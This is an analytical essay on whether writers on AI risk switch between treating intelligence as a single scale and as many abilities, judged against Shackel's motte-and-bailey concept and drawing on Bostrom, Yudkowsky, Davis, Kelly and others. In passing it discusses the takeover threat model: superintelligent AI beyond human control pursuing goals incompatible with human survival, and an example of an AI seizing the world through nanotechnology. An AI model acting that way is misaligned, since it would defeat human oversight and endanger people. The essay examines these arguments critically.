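# Do AI risk writers switch between a single scale of intelligence and a multidimensional one? Judging the motte-and-bailey charge

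## What a motte-and-bailey charge has to show

The superintelligence argument holds that machines could far surpass people intellectually, and that the outcome could be a catastrophe for humanity. The statistician I. J. Good gave an early statement of the first half in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and the resulting intelligence explosion would leave human intelligence far behind. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, defined superintelligence as any intellect that far outperforms people "in virtually all domains of interest". *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*,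 by the philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021), quotes both passages and reduces the argument to two premises: first, that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and second, that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. If both premises hold, a machine that nobody can stop might pursue something incompatible with human survival.

Critics say that risk writers (authors who argue that superintelligent AI could be catastrophic, not companies advertising their products) frighten readers by talking of superhuman IQ and drawing a ladder with a mouse near the bottom, Einstein near the top and a machine climbing past him. According to these critics, when somebody objects that intelligence is not a ladder, the writers reply that they only meant a machine better than people at nearly everything, and later they go back to using the ladder. The bailey is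 the strong claim that a writer wants accepted but finds hard to defend. In this case it is that intelligence is a single scale on which every mind has a place. The motte is the weaker, easily defended claim that the writer offers under attack, which here is that a machine could surpass people in nearly all abilities. Risk writers answer that they never believed in a single scale.

### Scalars, profiles and IQ

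A scalar is a quantity that can be expressed as one number, such as a temperature. Given any two temperatures, either they are equal or one is higher. A multidimensional quantity consists of several abilities that can be combined into one number only through a disputable choice of weights. Suppose one student gets 90 in mathematics and 40 in languages, and another gets 60 and 80. With equal weights, the second student is ahead, 70 to 65. If mathematics counts double, the first is ahead, 73 to 67. The marks don't determine which weights are right. But a student with 95 and 85 would beat both whatever the weights, and this relation, called dominance, allows some comparisons even where no single scale exists.

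Bostrom's definition works roughly this way, comparing a machine with people domain by domain. Yudkowsky is more explicit in *Superintelligent*, a 2016 entry on the AI Alignment Forum. He grades performance in each domain in five steps, from subhuman to optimal, and requires a superintelligence to be strongly superhuman, or at least optimal, in every cognitive domain. The "optimal" clause covers games like tic-tac-toe, where a machine cannot beat a person who plays perfectly. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to Bostrom's book, summarises the forms of superintelligence he distinguishes. A speed superintelligence does what a person does, only faster. A collective one consists of many smaller intellects, and a quality one does tasks that people in practice cannot do at all.

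Texts that give these definitions often use looser wording as well. The introductory *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) uses AI researcher Shane Legg's definition of intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. It also describes a machine that becomes "vastly more intelligent than the smartest human being on Earth". That phrase could be shorthand for the definition, or it could rank the machine and the person on a single scale. Much of the dispute is over phrases like this.

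A superhuman IQ is not a measurement, although it sounds like one. IQ began as the ratio of mental age to chronological age, but most tests have dropped the ratio. According to the reference entry *Intelligence Quotient*, a score now expresses a person's ability relative to norms, usually for people of the same age. The mean is 100 and the standard deviation is 15, so about 95% of people score between 70 and 130. Scores become less reliable at the extremes.

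*Reducing the Bias of Norm Scores in Non-Representative Samples* shows one way of producing such numbers. The researchers generated raw scores on a 31-item test for 24 million simulated people, split them by age into 2,190 groups of about 11,000, ranked each group, and converted each rank into the matching point on a bell curve. Someone alone at the top of such a group would get an IQ in the high 150s, whether they beat the runner-up by one item or ten. If a tester ranked all of the roughly eight billion people alive in the same way, the top score would be about 195. An IQ of 1,000 would lie sixty standard deviations above the mean, and no human population is large enough to make that score meaningful.

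Some tests convert raw scores without ranking them. *The GRoNC*, a set of guidelines for reporting test scores, also describes a linear conversion, which shifts and stretches the raw scores to the desired mean and spread but keeps their relative spacing. But raw scores are points on a particular test, and equal numbers of points need not be equal amounts of ability. *A Misuse of IQ Scores* puts IQ at best on an ordinal scale, which gives only an order, so the step from 100 to 115 may be a different amount of ability from the step from 130 to 145. An IQ score is in effect a rank within a human population, so it makes no sense to say that a machine has ten times the IQ of a person. There could still be a single scale of intelligence, because a scale without units can put everyone in order. Critics need further arguments to show that no such order exists.

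### Shackel's castle

The philosopher Nicholas Shackel introduced the term "motte and bailey" in *The Vacuity of Postmodernist Methodology* (2005), as one of five names for rhetorical manoeuvres he found in postmodernist writing. It refers to a medieval castle in which a stone tower, the motte, stands on a mound surrounded by good land, the bailey. Nobody would choose to live in the dark, dank tower, whose only purpose is to make the land easier to keep. Under serious attack, the defenders withdraw to the tower, wait until the attackers give up, and then reoccupy the land. In a debate, the land is an exciting doctrine that would change how people think if it were true. The tower is a doctrine that hardly anyone would dispute, so hardly anyone would bother to advance it for its own sake.

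Shackel's worked example is Michel Foucault on truth. Foucault makes the striking claims that truth is "already power" and that the political question is "truth itself", and these claims are the bailey. He also defines "truth" as a system of ordered procedures for producing, regulating and circulating statements. Shackel replaces the word "truth" with this definition throughout the passage, which leaves the motte, a set of mundane observations about how institutions govern which statements circulate.

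Shackel then considers the defence that Foucault was not redefining a word but offering a theory, on which a belief is true exactly when society has manufactured it. He tests the theory against a condition from the logician Alfred Tarski: any theory of truth has to allow that "snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white, and likewise for every other sentence. In Ptolemy's time society manufactured the belief that the sun revolves around the earth, so the theory makes that belief true. It then follows from Tarski's condition that the sun did revolve around the earth, which is absurd. The theory is therefore exciting but false, and Foucault's claims are true only if he was redefining a word, which makes them dull.

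The Foucault example shows that a more defensible claim was available to retreat to. Shackel's example of someone actually retreating is the literary theorist Stanley Fish, who responded after the physicist Alan Sokal got a parody of postmodernism published as a serious paper. Fish explained that sociologists of science regard the world as real, and that only our accounts of it are socially constructed. This is milder than the claim Shackel sets against it, that no world exists independently of human beings. But Shackel takes the wording of the strong claim from Sokal's parody. To convict Fish, or the sociologists he was speaking for, we would want the strong claim in their own words. Shackel's other case is better in this respect, because Berger and Luckmann made both the strong claim and the weak one. They called their book *The Social Construction of Reality* and remarked early in it that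 they meant the construction of belief.

### From doctrine to everyday accusation

After the term spread through blogs, its inventor wrote in 2014 to correct people who called motte and bailey a fallacy or a kind of equivocation. He argued that a fallacy is an invalid argument, whereas a doctrine is a body of propositions, and that moving from one proposition to another need not involve an ambiguous word. A motte-and-bailey doctrine does make fallacies easy to commit, and the crudest is to offer arguments for the motte as though they supported the bailey. The correction also changes who can be at fault. A critic can't convict one person of a fallacy by combining that person's statement with someone else's. But if several people profess the same doctrine, and some advance the bailey while others shield them by defending the motte, he thinks a critic may fairly hold the doctrine's adherents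 to account.

Most people who use the phrase today probably mean something closer to the blogger Scott Alexander's version, from *All In All, Another Brick In The Motte*, also from 2014. Someone makes a bold statement, retreats to an obvious one when challenged, claims to have meant that all along, and returns to the bold statement once the argument is over. One of Alexander's examples closely resembles the charge against risk writers. Some people are certain that a "singularity" is coming, because the word only means a time when technology has become unimaginably different. Everywhere else they use it for a specific scenario of intelligence explosion, which needs much more evidence.

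Alexander, crediting a friend, cautions that the motte and bailey is the mirror image of the "weak man", in which a critic attacks a real but unrepresentatively foolish opponent. Two people who know both terms can accuse each other forever. A risk writer accused of really believing in a single scale of intelligence will say that the critic has singled out a crude version of the view and ignored the definitions. Alexander's remedy is to drop the contested word and argue over specific propositions.

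Shackel's account is also ambiguous about whether a theory's structure alone can make it a motte-and-bailey. He says that a theory may qualify if it has a core of defensible but dull doctrines surrounded by exciting but lightly defensible ones. That describes most theories anyone is still working on. Researchers normally hold some claims firmly and conjecture others, and they may honestly misjudge where the boundary lies. How defensible a claim is also depends on who is defending it, because one adherent may have good arguments for the outer claims while another can defend only the core. The fault must therefore lie in how people argue, in what Shackel calls "systematic vacillation". Somebody who gives up the strong claim under criticism and stays with the weak one has conceded a point. Nor is it a fault to come back later with a proper defence of the strong claim.

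Shackel nevertheless writes that the diagnosis is "invariably fatal". Vacillation, if present, discredits the way people have defended a doctrine, but it leaves open whether the bailey is false and does not count against the motte. Proof that risk writers had switched between two claims would not make it less likely that a machine will surpass people at nearly everything.

### Five tests

The five tests below are this report's own, since neither Shackel nor Alexander gives a checklist. The tests are based on their accounts and on the objections to those accounts.

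1. **The writer asserted or used the strong claim.** An explicit statement is the best evidence, but a diagram counts if the writer reasons from the order or the distances in it. A critic's paraphrase does not count.
2. **The weak claim is a different claim and easier to defend.** A machine could outdo people at nearly everything even if crows, octopuses and toddlers fitted into no common order, so the two claims do come apart.
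3. **The same writer made both claims, or a group answerable for both did.** Co-authorship or an explicit endorsement would make a group answerable. Working on the same subject would not.
4. **The writer offered the weak claim when somebody attacked the strong one.** Dates matter here. A definition that a writer published before any critic complained is poor evidence of retreat, although Foucault's case shows that an author can build the tower in advance.
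5. **The writer afterwards still drew conclusions that need the strong claim.** Without this return, the episode was a clarification or a concession.

Judging whether a writer has returned to the bailey takes the most work. Using Shackel's crossing-out method, a reader can replace "more intelligent" in a later passage with "better at nearly every ability" and see whether the conclusion still follows.

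The superintelligence case fits Shackel's metaphor badly in one respect. His motte is a position nobody wants to occupy, but the prospect of a machine that surpasses people in nearly all abilities is interesting in itself and may be all that a risk writer wants to establish. If it supports every alarming conclusion without help, the writer had little reason to keep the bailey, the single scale of intelligence, except perhaps that a single scale is easier to picture.

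### Three charges that are easy to confuse with it

A critic may object that the argument needs a single scale of intelligence and that no such scale exists. This objection doesn't depend on who said what to whom, and if it is right, the argument fails even when its defenders are candid. A defender can answer by showing that the argument works with the weaker claim alone. Readers can distinguish this legitimate answer from a retreat to the motte only by what the defender goes on to say.

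Equivocation is the use of one word in two senses within an argument that needs one sense throughout. Müller and Cannon bring this charge against the two premises they reconstruct. They argue that the premise about superintelligence refers to a greater degree of the general intelligence humans have, while the premise about goals refers to instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given end. If the premises use different senses, the argument is invalid. If "intelligence" is general in both, one would expect the machine to reflect on its goals and perhaps revise them, as people sometimes do. If it is instrumental in both, they ask how a program that plays superb chess but has no information about anything beyond the board would become a danger to anyone. Olle Häggström replied in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021)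 that the argument still holds when the concepts are analysed carefully. Whoever is right, the dispute is about a single argument, and the charge doesn't require anyone to have retreated from one claim to another. The dispute is also about kinds of intelligence, and Müller and Cannon mention only in passing that they doubt intelligence varies along just one dimension.

The mildest possibility is that a writer uses a single scale to simplify things for beginners and draws no conclusion that depends on it. The crossing-out method separates these harmless uses from the rest. For example, "A machine more intelligent than the best engineers could design better machines" can be rewritten without the scale as "a machine better than the best engineers at engineering could design better machines". The method rules out a prediction that AI will pass quickly from the level of a dull person to that of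 Einstein because the two are close together on the scale, since without the scale there is no distance between them.

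## What critics say about the single scale of intelligence

Most published criticism of the single scale says that risk writers are wrong, which is a milder charge than saying they switch claims. More serious charges are also harder to prove. A critic who calls the single scale a false assumption has to show only that a writer relies on it and that intelligence doesn't work that way. A critic who alleges equivocation must also read the writer's argument closely, and one who alleges a retreat under pressure must show that the case passes all five tests.

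### A false assumption

The computer scientist Ernest Davis reviewed Bostrom's book in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (2014), which the journal *Artificial Intelligence* printed in March 2015. He praised the opening chapters as the best survey he had seen of the routes to superhuman intelligence. His first objection to the rest of the book is that Bostrom treats intelligence as a potentially infinite quantity with a "well-defined, one-dimensional value", and even writes differential equations for its growth.

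Davis expected Bostrom to answer that the single number was a simplification meant to make the analysis concrete. But Davis thinks the argument depends on that simplification, and that without it Bostrom has much less reason to expect machines to pass quickly from human to superhuman intelligence. Processing speed, brain size and memory can each be given as a number, but nobody knows how these numbers relate to intelligence. There is also no useful definition of intelligence that applies across animal species.

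Bostrom had already made the reply that Davis predicted. MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation* (2015) points out that Bostrom, in his book, calls one-dimensionality a simplifying assumption and suggests a many-dimensional profile of abilities as an alternative. That caveat can't show whether his argument works without a single number for intelligence.

Davis also accepts more of the scale than his objection suggests. Bostrom, following Yudkowsky, says that the difference between Einstein and the village idiot is tiny compared with the difference between man and mouse. Davis calls this "true and important", although comparing the sizes of these differences requires a scale that has distances. He rejects the timetable that Bostrom draws from it, in which AI takes much longer to get from mouse to man than from the average man to Einstein. Davis argues that the step to Einstein might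 be the hard one, because exceptional minds are rare and scientists therefore know less about what made Einstein exceptional than about the thinking everyone does.

Davis also raises an objection in the review that would hold even if a single scale existed. Bostrom expects a large gain in intelligence to bring a large gain in power, as it did when humans appeared. But Davis notes that brains grew much more before humans appeared, without any such effect. He asks what would follow if a supercomputer compared to a person as an elephant compares to a mouse.

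The technology writer Kevin Kelly rejects the single scale in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017). He says most technical people picture intelligence as Bostrom graphs it, on a line from a small animal to a genius, like loudness in decibels. That makes it easy to imagine machines continuing up the line past genius. Kelly compares this scale to the ladder of evolution, which rises from fish to reptiles, mammals and finally people. Biologists have abandoned that ladder because every living species has the same three billion years of successful reproduction behind it.

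Kelly tests the idea of a single scale by asking readers to rank eight animals by intelligence, including a parrot, an octopus, a blue whale and a gorilla. He says no scientific evidence supports any such order. A squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but it is dim in other ways. Kelly admits that the animals might all have some general intelligence that nobody has learned to measure. The lack of a measurement is therefore not enough to support his flat statement that there is no ladder of intelligence.

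Kelly concludes that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept. That doesn't follow from his animal examples, because a machine better than people at every ability would count as smarter whatever weights we chose. But he also denies that anyone will build such a machine, writing that AIs will exceed people in many dimensions but "no one entity will do all we do better". He argues that engineers can't optimise everything at once, so a mind that does everything will do each thing worse than a specialised one.

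Kelly's objection is a problem for the motte-and-bailey charge, since the motte is supposed to be a claim that hardly anyone disputes. But his argument is not strong, because a general machine could lose to the best specialised machine in every field and still beat every person in every field.

The philosopher Vincent Müller (2020) is more guarded in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*. He writes that Bostrom and the futurist Ray Kurzweil "seem to assume" that intelligence is one-dimensional and that the set of intelligent agents is well-ordered. In mathematics, a set is well-ordered if its members form a line and every non-empty subset has a first member. A single scale of intelligence requires only the line, so that of any two minds, one is more intelligent or they are equal. Müller adds that neither author discusses intelligence at any length in his books. Fodor makes the same complaint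 in *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* and counts three different conceptions of intelligence in Bostrom's book.

Müller infers an assumption partly from what the two authors left out, which may be why he says "seem". He still thinks the risk is worth discussing, because even a very small probability of losing control of superintelligent machines would justify it. Philosophers continue to argue against the scale. Chilson and Schwitzgebel, for example, reject linear models of intelligence in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026).

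Objections to general AI can sound like objections to a single scale of intelligence. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) call artificial general intelligence (AGI) a flawed concept and question whether even humans are truly general. AGI is often defined as AI that can do everything a person can. The psychologist Steven Pinker asks who cares whether the best driver among autonomous vehicles would also make a good babysitter. These critics doubt that one system should or could do everything. Someone could disagree with them and still reject the single scale, because a system with a wide range of abilities needn't fit on one.

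### A word with two senses

Magnus Vinding's *Response to a Conversation on “Intelligence”* (2017) answers an exchange between Tobias Baumann and Lukas Gloor that apparently began with the claim that intelligence is people's only advantage over lions. Vinding takes "intelligence" here to mean cognitive abilities, and replies that a competent head without arms or legs would not escape a lion. He argues that people came to dominate other animals because they also walk upright, have vocal cords and skilful hands, and can acquire culture, which let them build up tools over many generations.

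Vinding distinguishes between IQ, cognitive abilities in general, and the ability to achieve goals. He agrees that you can learn a lot about a person from their IQ, but it doesn't measure every cognitive ability, and achieving goals takes much besides cognition. The mathematician John von Neumann comes up in Baumann and Gloor's discussion as someone who accomplished far more than an average brain could. Vinding accepts this but doubts that von Neumann would have been any good at taking over the world, the goal that matters in arguments about dangerous AI. He suggests that politicians such as Putin or Trump are better examples of that ability, which may not depend only on their brains.

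Vinding's distinctions show how an argument could go wrong. "People dominate other animals because of their intelligence" is plausible if intelligence includes everything that helps people achieve their goals, including tools and culture. "A machine could be more intelligent than any person" might be true if intelligence means the reasoning that IQ tests measure. Unless "intelligence" means the same thing in both claims, they don't show that the machine would dominate people. Vinding doesn't set out the argument in this form or call it equivocation, and he is answering Baumann and Gloor, not Bostrom. To show that Bostrom equivocates, a critic would have to find the change of meaning in Bostrom's own text.

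Vinding uses the term "intelligence reification" for the error of treating many abilities as one thing. He compares IQ to a country's gross domestic product, a single informative number that depends on many activities. He says nobody seems to fear that GDP will explode once it reaches a certain level, and asks why anyone should expect intelligence to do so.

He extends the broad sense to companies in *When Machines Improve Machines*, an excerpt from his book *Reflections on Intelligence*. If a superintelligence is a "super goal achiever", he argues, the chip maker Intel already is one. Vinding takes the example from the software engineer Ramez Naam, who described in 2010 how Intel's engineers use its latest chips to design faster ones. The company improves its own means of improvement, yet this has not led to runaway growth. Vinding thinks asking whether intelligence can explode is basically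 asking whether the economy can grow explosively.

But this gloss also changes the meaning of a word, because Bostrom's definition covers virtually all domains of interest, whereas Intel specializes in designing chips. The Intel example is a good objection to defining intelligence simply as success in achieving goals, but a much weaker one to Bostrom's definition.

In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) describes facing a similar question. When he defined intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains, his questioner replied that Donald Trump must then be the most intelligent person in the world. Patel admits that he had basically defined intelligence as power, and notes that one could instead define it as the ability to handle abstract concepts. His example is closer to Müller and Cannon's charge about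 general and instrumental intelligence, because power and abstract reasoning differ whether or not either fits on a single scale. Vinding's distinction bears more directly on the single scale, because IQ is one number and the ability to achieve goals need not be.

*The Futility of Intelligence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests testing whether "intelligence" explains anything by deleting it wherever it is used as an explanation and checking whether the sentence loses anything. One of its examples is an AI that takes over the world by using "superhuman intelligence" to invent nanotechnology. This criticism is hard to reconcile with the others, because a word that contributes nothing to an argument can't be introducing a hidden scale.

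### Assumptions that nobody states

Risk writers can answer many of these critics by saying they never claimed there was a single scale, but *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) gives a reason not to treat that answer as final. The paper places AI researchers on a spectrum from realists, who hold that intelligence is a single, universal capacity that can be measured in any system, to pluralists, who think it consists of diverse capacities, each tied to its circumstances, which no universal measure can capture. For example, a desert ant finds its way home by keeping track of distance and direction. This works on featureless ground but would fail badly in a forest, so pluralists see no universal standard for comparing the ant with an animal that navigates by landmarks.

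According to Oldenburg and colleagues, researchers' methods and interpretations reveal their position on intelligence even when they don't declare one. A realist combines results from different domains into one benchmark score and says that one system "is more intelligent than" another. Someone in the middle says "more intelligent at task T", and a pluralist rejects the comparison. Realists attribute a system's failures to engineering problems that more data or a larger model could fix, whereas pluralists see a fundamental mismatch with human thinking.

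To illustrate the contrast, the paper uses *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2023), in which Bubeck and colleagues interpret GPT-4's competence in many fields as an early form of AGI and its weaknesses as missing components. In 2021, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell had warned against interpreting progress this way. She borrowed a comparison from the engineer Stuart Dreyfus, who said it was like claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

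Even a definition that sounds many-sided can produce a single number. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter turned the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ w<sub>μ</sub> V<sub>μ</sub><sup>π</sup>, summed over every environment μ in the set E

V<sub>μ</sub><sup>π</sup> is the value that agent π achieves in environment μ, and w<sub>μ</sub> is the weight given to that environment. Adding the weighted values gives each agent one number. Oldenburg and colleagues take the weights as a sign of realism, because using them assumes that success in one environment can be weighed against success in another. As with the two students' marks, changing the weights can reverse the agents' ranking. A writer who quotes only the verbal definition hasn't chosen any weights and so isn't committed to the number.

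If Oldenburg and colleagues are right, critics can fairly charge a writer with relying on a single scale of intelligence even if the writer sincerely denies that one exists. For example, a writer might say in chapter one that intelligence has many dimensions, then in chapter five put a mouse, a person and a machine on a line and use the distances between them to predict how soon the machine will pass the person. That prediction relies on a single scale, even if the writer meant what they said in chapter one.

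These signs can mislead, though. "X is more intelligent than Y" may mean only that X is better at everything. Oldenburg and colleagues say that realism needn't rank all systems on a single scale, since different systems might be best under different resource limits. They also allow mixed positions, such as believing in many forms of intelligence while using simplified methods for practical reasons. Their list of realist signs also includes a focus on the risks of AGI, which would count against every AI risk writer because of their subject.

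Oldenburg and colleagues acknowledge that pluralism has its own difficulty. If every successful adaptation counts as intelligence, the word no longer distinguishes anything. They suggest that pluralists study other properties, such as how dangerous a system is to other agents, which is what risk writers originally wanted to know.

### Retreat under pressure

The most serious accusation, the full motte-and-bailey charge, is hard to find in print. Searches turn up no critics who use the phrase "motte and bailey" about the single scale, though someone may well have done so in a comment thread or a tweet.

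The writer Venkatesh Rao (2021), in *Moar Trash-talking Singularitarianism*, applies the motte-and-bailey metaphor to AGI in a different sense. He calls AGI a leap of faith that "a series of mottes will converge to a bailey", and compares this to believing that better and better airplanes will eventually lead to a time machine. The mottes are presumably particular advances in AI, and the bailey is general intelligence. He doesn't describe anyone giving up a strong claim and returning to it later. His complaint is closer to the crudest of Shackel's fallacies, using arguments for the motte to support the bailey.

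*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes an explicit motte-and-bailey charge about a different part of the argument, the orthogonality thesis. This is the premise that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any goal. The motte is the claim that such combinations are theoretically possible. The post describes two baileys. The "inner" one is that AI has a substantial chance of being unfriendly, and the "outer" one is that we should expect almost no relationship between intelligence and motivation, which would make safe AI extremely unlikely. According to the post, conflating these claims exaggerates the chance of hostile AI. None of the three claims is about whether intelligence has one dimension or many.

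Among critics of the single scale, Davis comes closest to making the motte-and-bailey charge. He identifies a strong claim, predicts the weaker one that Bostrom would offer if asked, and argues that Bostrom's conclusions need the strong claim anyway. But Davis only predicts this retreat, and a caveat that Bostrom published before the review can't have been a response to it. To support the charge, a critic would need an exchange in which Bostrom or another risk writer retreated to the weaker claim when challenged and later returned to the strong one.

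### IQ and its history

Some critics dislike talk of a machine's IQ for reasons unrelated to whether machines could become dangerous. In *The Mismeasure of Man*, the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould attacked the idea that a single number could rank everyone on "a linear scale of intrinsic and unalterable mental worth". A *New Atlantis* commentary on Kelly's essay quotes this passage and recalls that eugenicists a century ago wanted the state to forcibly sterilise people who scored below a certain level on IQ tests. To critics who have this history in mind, saying that a machine has a superhuman IQ applies to machines a scale that people once used to judge human worth.

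Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres connect eugenics with AGI in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), whose subtitle refers to "Eugenics and the promise of utopia through artificial general intelligence". *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) names them when it warns that AGI sceptics may treat their target as more uniform than it is. The warning matters for the charge against AI risk writers because their views of IQ differ widely. Evidence that some AGI enthusiasts inherited ideas from eugenicists would not show that Bostrom or Yudkowsky did, let alone that either switched between two claims about intelligence.

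The commentary in The New Atlantis accepts that people who are good at some cognitive tasks tend to be good at others, and that IQ tests have predictive power. It says that belief in g, psychologists' term for the general intelligence that IQ tests are meant to measure, has historically gone along with ranking people by worth, but that the two aren't logically linked. Someone could believe in a single scale for all minds and still think that everybody's life matters equally. Risk writers need a similar distinction, because if greater intelligence meant greater worth, it would be harder to explain why it would be a catastrophe for a machine to replace humanity.

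In the same sentence, Gould also objects that intelligence can't be reduced to one number. This objection doesn't depend on how eugenicists used IQ tests, and it counts against the superintelligence argument if that argument needs such a number. The historical objection gives writers a reason to choose a different comparison, but replacing "superhuman IQ" with "superhuman ability" would leave any reliance on a single scale in place.

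Mentioning an IQ does not prove that a writer believes in a single scale of intelligence. MIRI's reply to Davis quotes a passage in which Bostrom imagines learning that a future AI will have an IQ of 6,455. Bostrom says that we would have no idea what it could do.

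## Where risk writers draw intelligence as a single scale

A writer who puts a mouse, a person and a machine on one line may be using the line in one of four ways. It is an illustration if a reader can delete it without losing a step of the argument. It is a ranking if the conclusion depends on the order, such as the machine being further along than the person. It is a distance if the conclusion depends on the spacing, as when a writer argues that AI will soon pass Einstein because Einstein is only a little way past the average person. It is a measurement if the writer assigns a number, such as an IQ of 300 for the machine.

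A writer can rank a machine above a person without assuming a single scale of intelligence, if the machine is at least as good on every dimension and better on at least one. But this kind of dominance doesn't determine how far the machine is above the person, or whether that gap is wider than the one between a person and a mouse. A writer who relies on such comparisons has to defend a stronger claim than the motte.

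The seven texts counted below were chosen because they put minds on a scale, so they show how well-known writers used the scale but not how common its use is. Six are by risk writers, and the seventh is a popular series that risk organisations recommended. Judged by the most demanding use in each text, one uses the scale as an illustration, two use it to rank minds, and four use it to describe distances between minds. None uses it to report a measurement. The sample stops at 2016, so it doesn't cover later work by risk writers, including Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025).

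The count excludes company statements, because an AI firm's description of its products is not evidence of what risk writers believe. Companies also don't always describe intelligence as a single scale. In its 2025 statement on AGI, which Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Google DeepMind refers to AI "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks", which is a comparison across many tasks.

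### Illustrations and rankings

The illustration comes from *Plenty of Room Above Us*, an introductory text on the intelligence explosion. The text argues that human ability is not a natural plateau, because it is limited by accidents of biology such as how slowly neurons fire and how large a skull can fit through the birth canal. It adds that the difference between Einstein and a village idiot is "dwarfed" by the difference between the village idiot and a mouse. The argument doesn't use this comparison of distances. The gap between people and mice gives no information about how much room there is above people, but the slow neurons and the narrow birth canal suggest that there is some.

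Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2009), a short answer to that year's Edge Question and not the later book, uses "intelligence" for a "panoply of cognitive capacities" that includes creativity, social intuition and wisdom. He then predicts that the step from human-level AI to superintelligence will probably be much quicker than the step from current AI to human level. This prediction compares how long the two steps take, which doesn't require measuring the distance between levels of intelligence. Bostrom bases it on particular advantages of machines, such as artificial neurons that can operate a million times faster than biological ones. He also describes a machine that designs a smarter successor. His argument therefore depends on an order in which superintelligence comes after human level, and he defines that order domain by domain.

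Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), both then at MIRI, describe an intelligence explosion as a chain of events leading fairly rapidly from human-level AI to systems whose capabilities "far surpass those of biological humanity as a whole". This also ranks AI systems against humanity, but the plural "capabilities" fits a comparison across many abilities at least as well as it fits a single scale.

Bostrom's 2014 book gives a more elaborate ranking on page 63. He writes that the most advanced AI is far below the "human baseline" but may one day roughly match it. If its capabilities keep growing, it matches the combined intellect of humanity and eventually becomes a "strong superintelligence" far beyond that. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite the passage as evidence that Bostrom thinks machines and people can be ranked in an approximate linear order.

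They are right that Bostrom writes as though parity were one event. But he also says that AI is below the baseline "on any reasonable metric of general intellectual ability", which doesn't require choosing a metric. The difficulty begins when AI passes people on some metrics but not others. Bostrom could still date parity without a single scale, by placing it at the point when the machine's worst ability reaches human level. That standard is strict but coherent, and an AI that was brilliant at nearly everything but hopeless at one important task would not meet it.

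Chilson and Schwitzgebel also point out that intelligence can't grow exponentially unless there is a linear order for it to grow along. Exponential growth also requires a scale on which equal steps mean equal amounts of intelligence. Without one, we could stretch or squeeze the vertical axis of a graph and turn an exponential curve into a straight line while keeping every point in order. Bostrom's growth equation, two pages after the passage on the baseline, requires such a scale too.

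Writers who noticed the scale could avoid it. The philosopher David Chalmers introduced the term AI+ for a machine more intelligent than the most intelligent human. Shanahan (2012) borrowed the term but noted in a footnote that his usage relied less on "a notional scale of intelligence".

### Yudkowsky's diagrams

When Yudkowsky lectured on the intelligence explosion, he often drew a line with the village idiot at one end and Einstein at the other. He explains in his 2008 essay *My Childhood Role Model* that this is the scale of everyday life, where people deal only with other people. He then draws the scale he says we need for talking about AI. A mouse, a chimp, the village idiot and Einstein are near the left, with the last two next to each other, and the line continues to the right past Einstein.

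A third diagram shows a scale he regards as mistaken. Carl Shulman had observed that some academics who discuss transhumanism, the enhancement of people by technology, seem to have this scale in mind. It has seven evenly spaced points from the mouse to Einstein, who ranks above even the "transhuman".

Yudkowsky asserts the strong claim very plainly here. He puts animals, people and imaginary machines on one line, and he never calls the line a simplification in the essay. In a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) also refers to points on "the scale of minds-in-general". The count excludes this chapter because it would only add a second instance of the same writer's comparison from the same year.

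The essay also reports that the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter objected to the diagram's spacing at the 2006 Singularity Summit, saying that Einstein should be "way off on the right". In Yudkowsky's account, Hofstadter did not ask whether mice, people and machines belong on one line, a question Kelly and Müller later raised.

Yudkowsky says the remark left him speechless. He had reserved the right-hand side of the scale for a Jupiter Brain (a planet-sized computer) and various superminds from science fiction. He concedes that this is generalising from fictional evidence, which he calls a logical fallacy. His examples show that he could imagine minds far beyond Einstein's, but not where Einstein belongs on the scale.

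The exchange is evidence for only the first of the five tests of the motte-and-bailey charge, that the writer asserted the strong claim. Yudkowsky defended his spacing of the scale against someone who preferred a different spacing. Nobody attacked the single scale itself, and he did not retreat to a multidimensional definition.

The essay becomes harder to classify when Yudkowsky explains what the distances measure. He writes that the gap between the village idiot and Einstein is tiny "in the space of brain designs", and far smaller than the gap between the village idiot and a chimpanzee. Both men have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, though Einstein may have had some minor genetic differences.

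Things can be near or far apart without lying on a line. Oxford is closer to London than to Edinburgh, but that doesn't put the cities in an order. Differences in brain design don't provide a direction either, since the distance between a chimp's brain and a person's is the same whichever one you start from. Yudkowsky must therefore take the order of his points from something else, presumably what each creature can do, and the spacing from how their brains are built.

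If we also based the spacing on what each creature can do, the diagram would depend on what we counted. If we count the words each can learn, the village idiot and Einstein are fairly close together, with the chimp far behind. If we count original contributions to physics, the chimp and the village idiot are both at zero and Einstein is far to the right, where Hofstadter wanted him. Neither count is a better measure of intelligence in general.

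Much of the essay doesn't depend on the diagrams. Yudkowsky argues that evolution shaped human brains for hunting and for arguing over the meat, so they are badly suited to science. People have trillions of synapses but must concentrate hard to multiply two three-digit numbers. If an important insight takes no more than five minutes, someone who sleeps eight hours a night has time for 5,760 of them a month, and no one can use their brain that efficiently. These observations would be enough to support his closing advice to choose ideals greater than any human being who has lived. The essay still counts as a claim about distances on the scale, because Yudkowsky asserts the spacing in his diagrams and defends it against Hofstadter.

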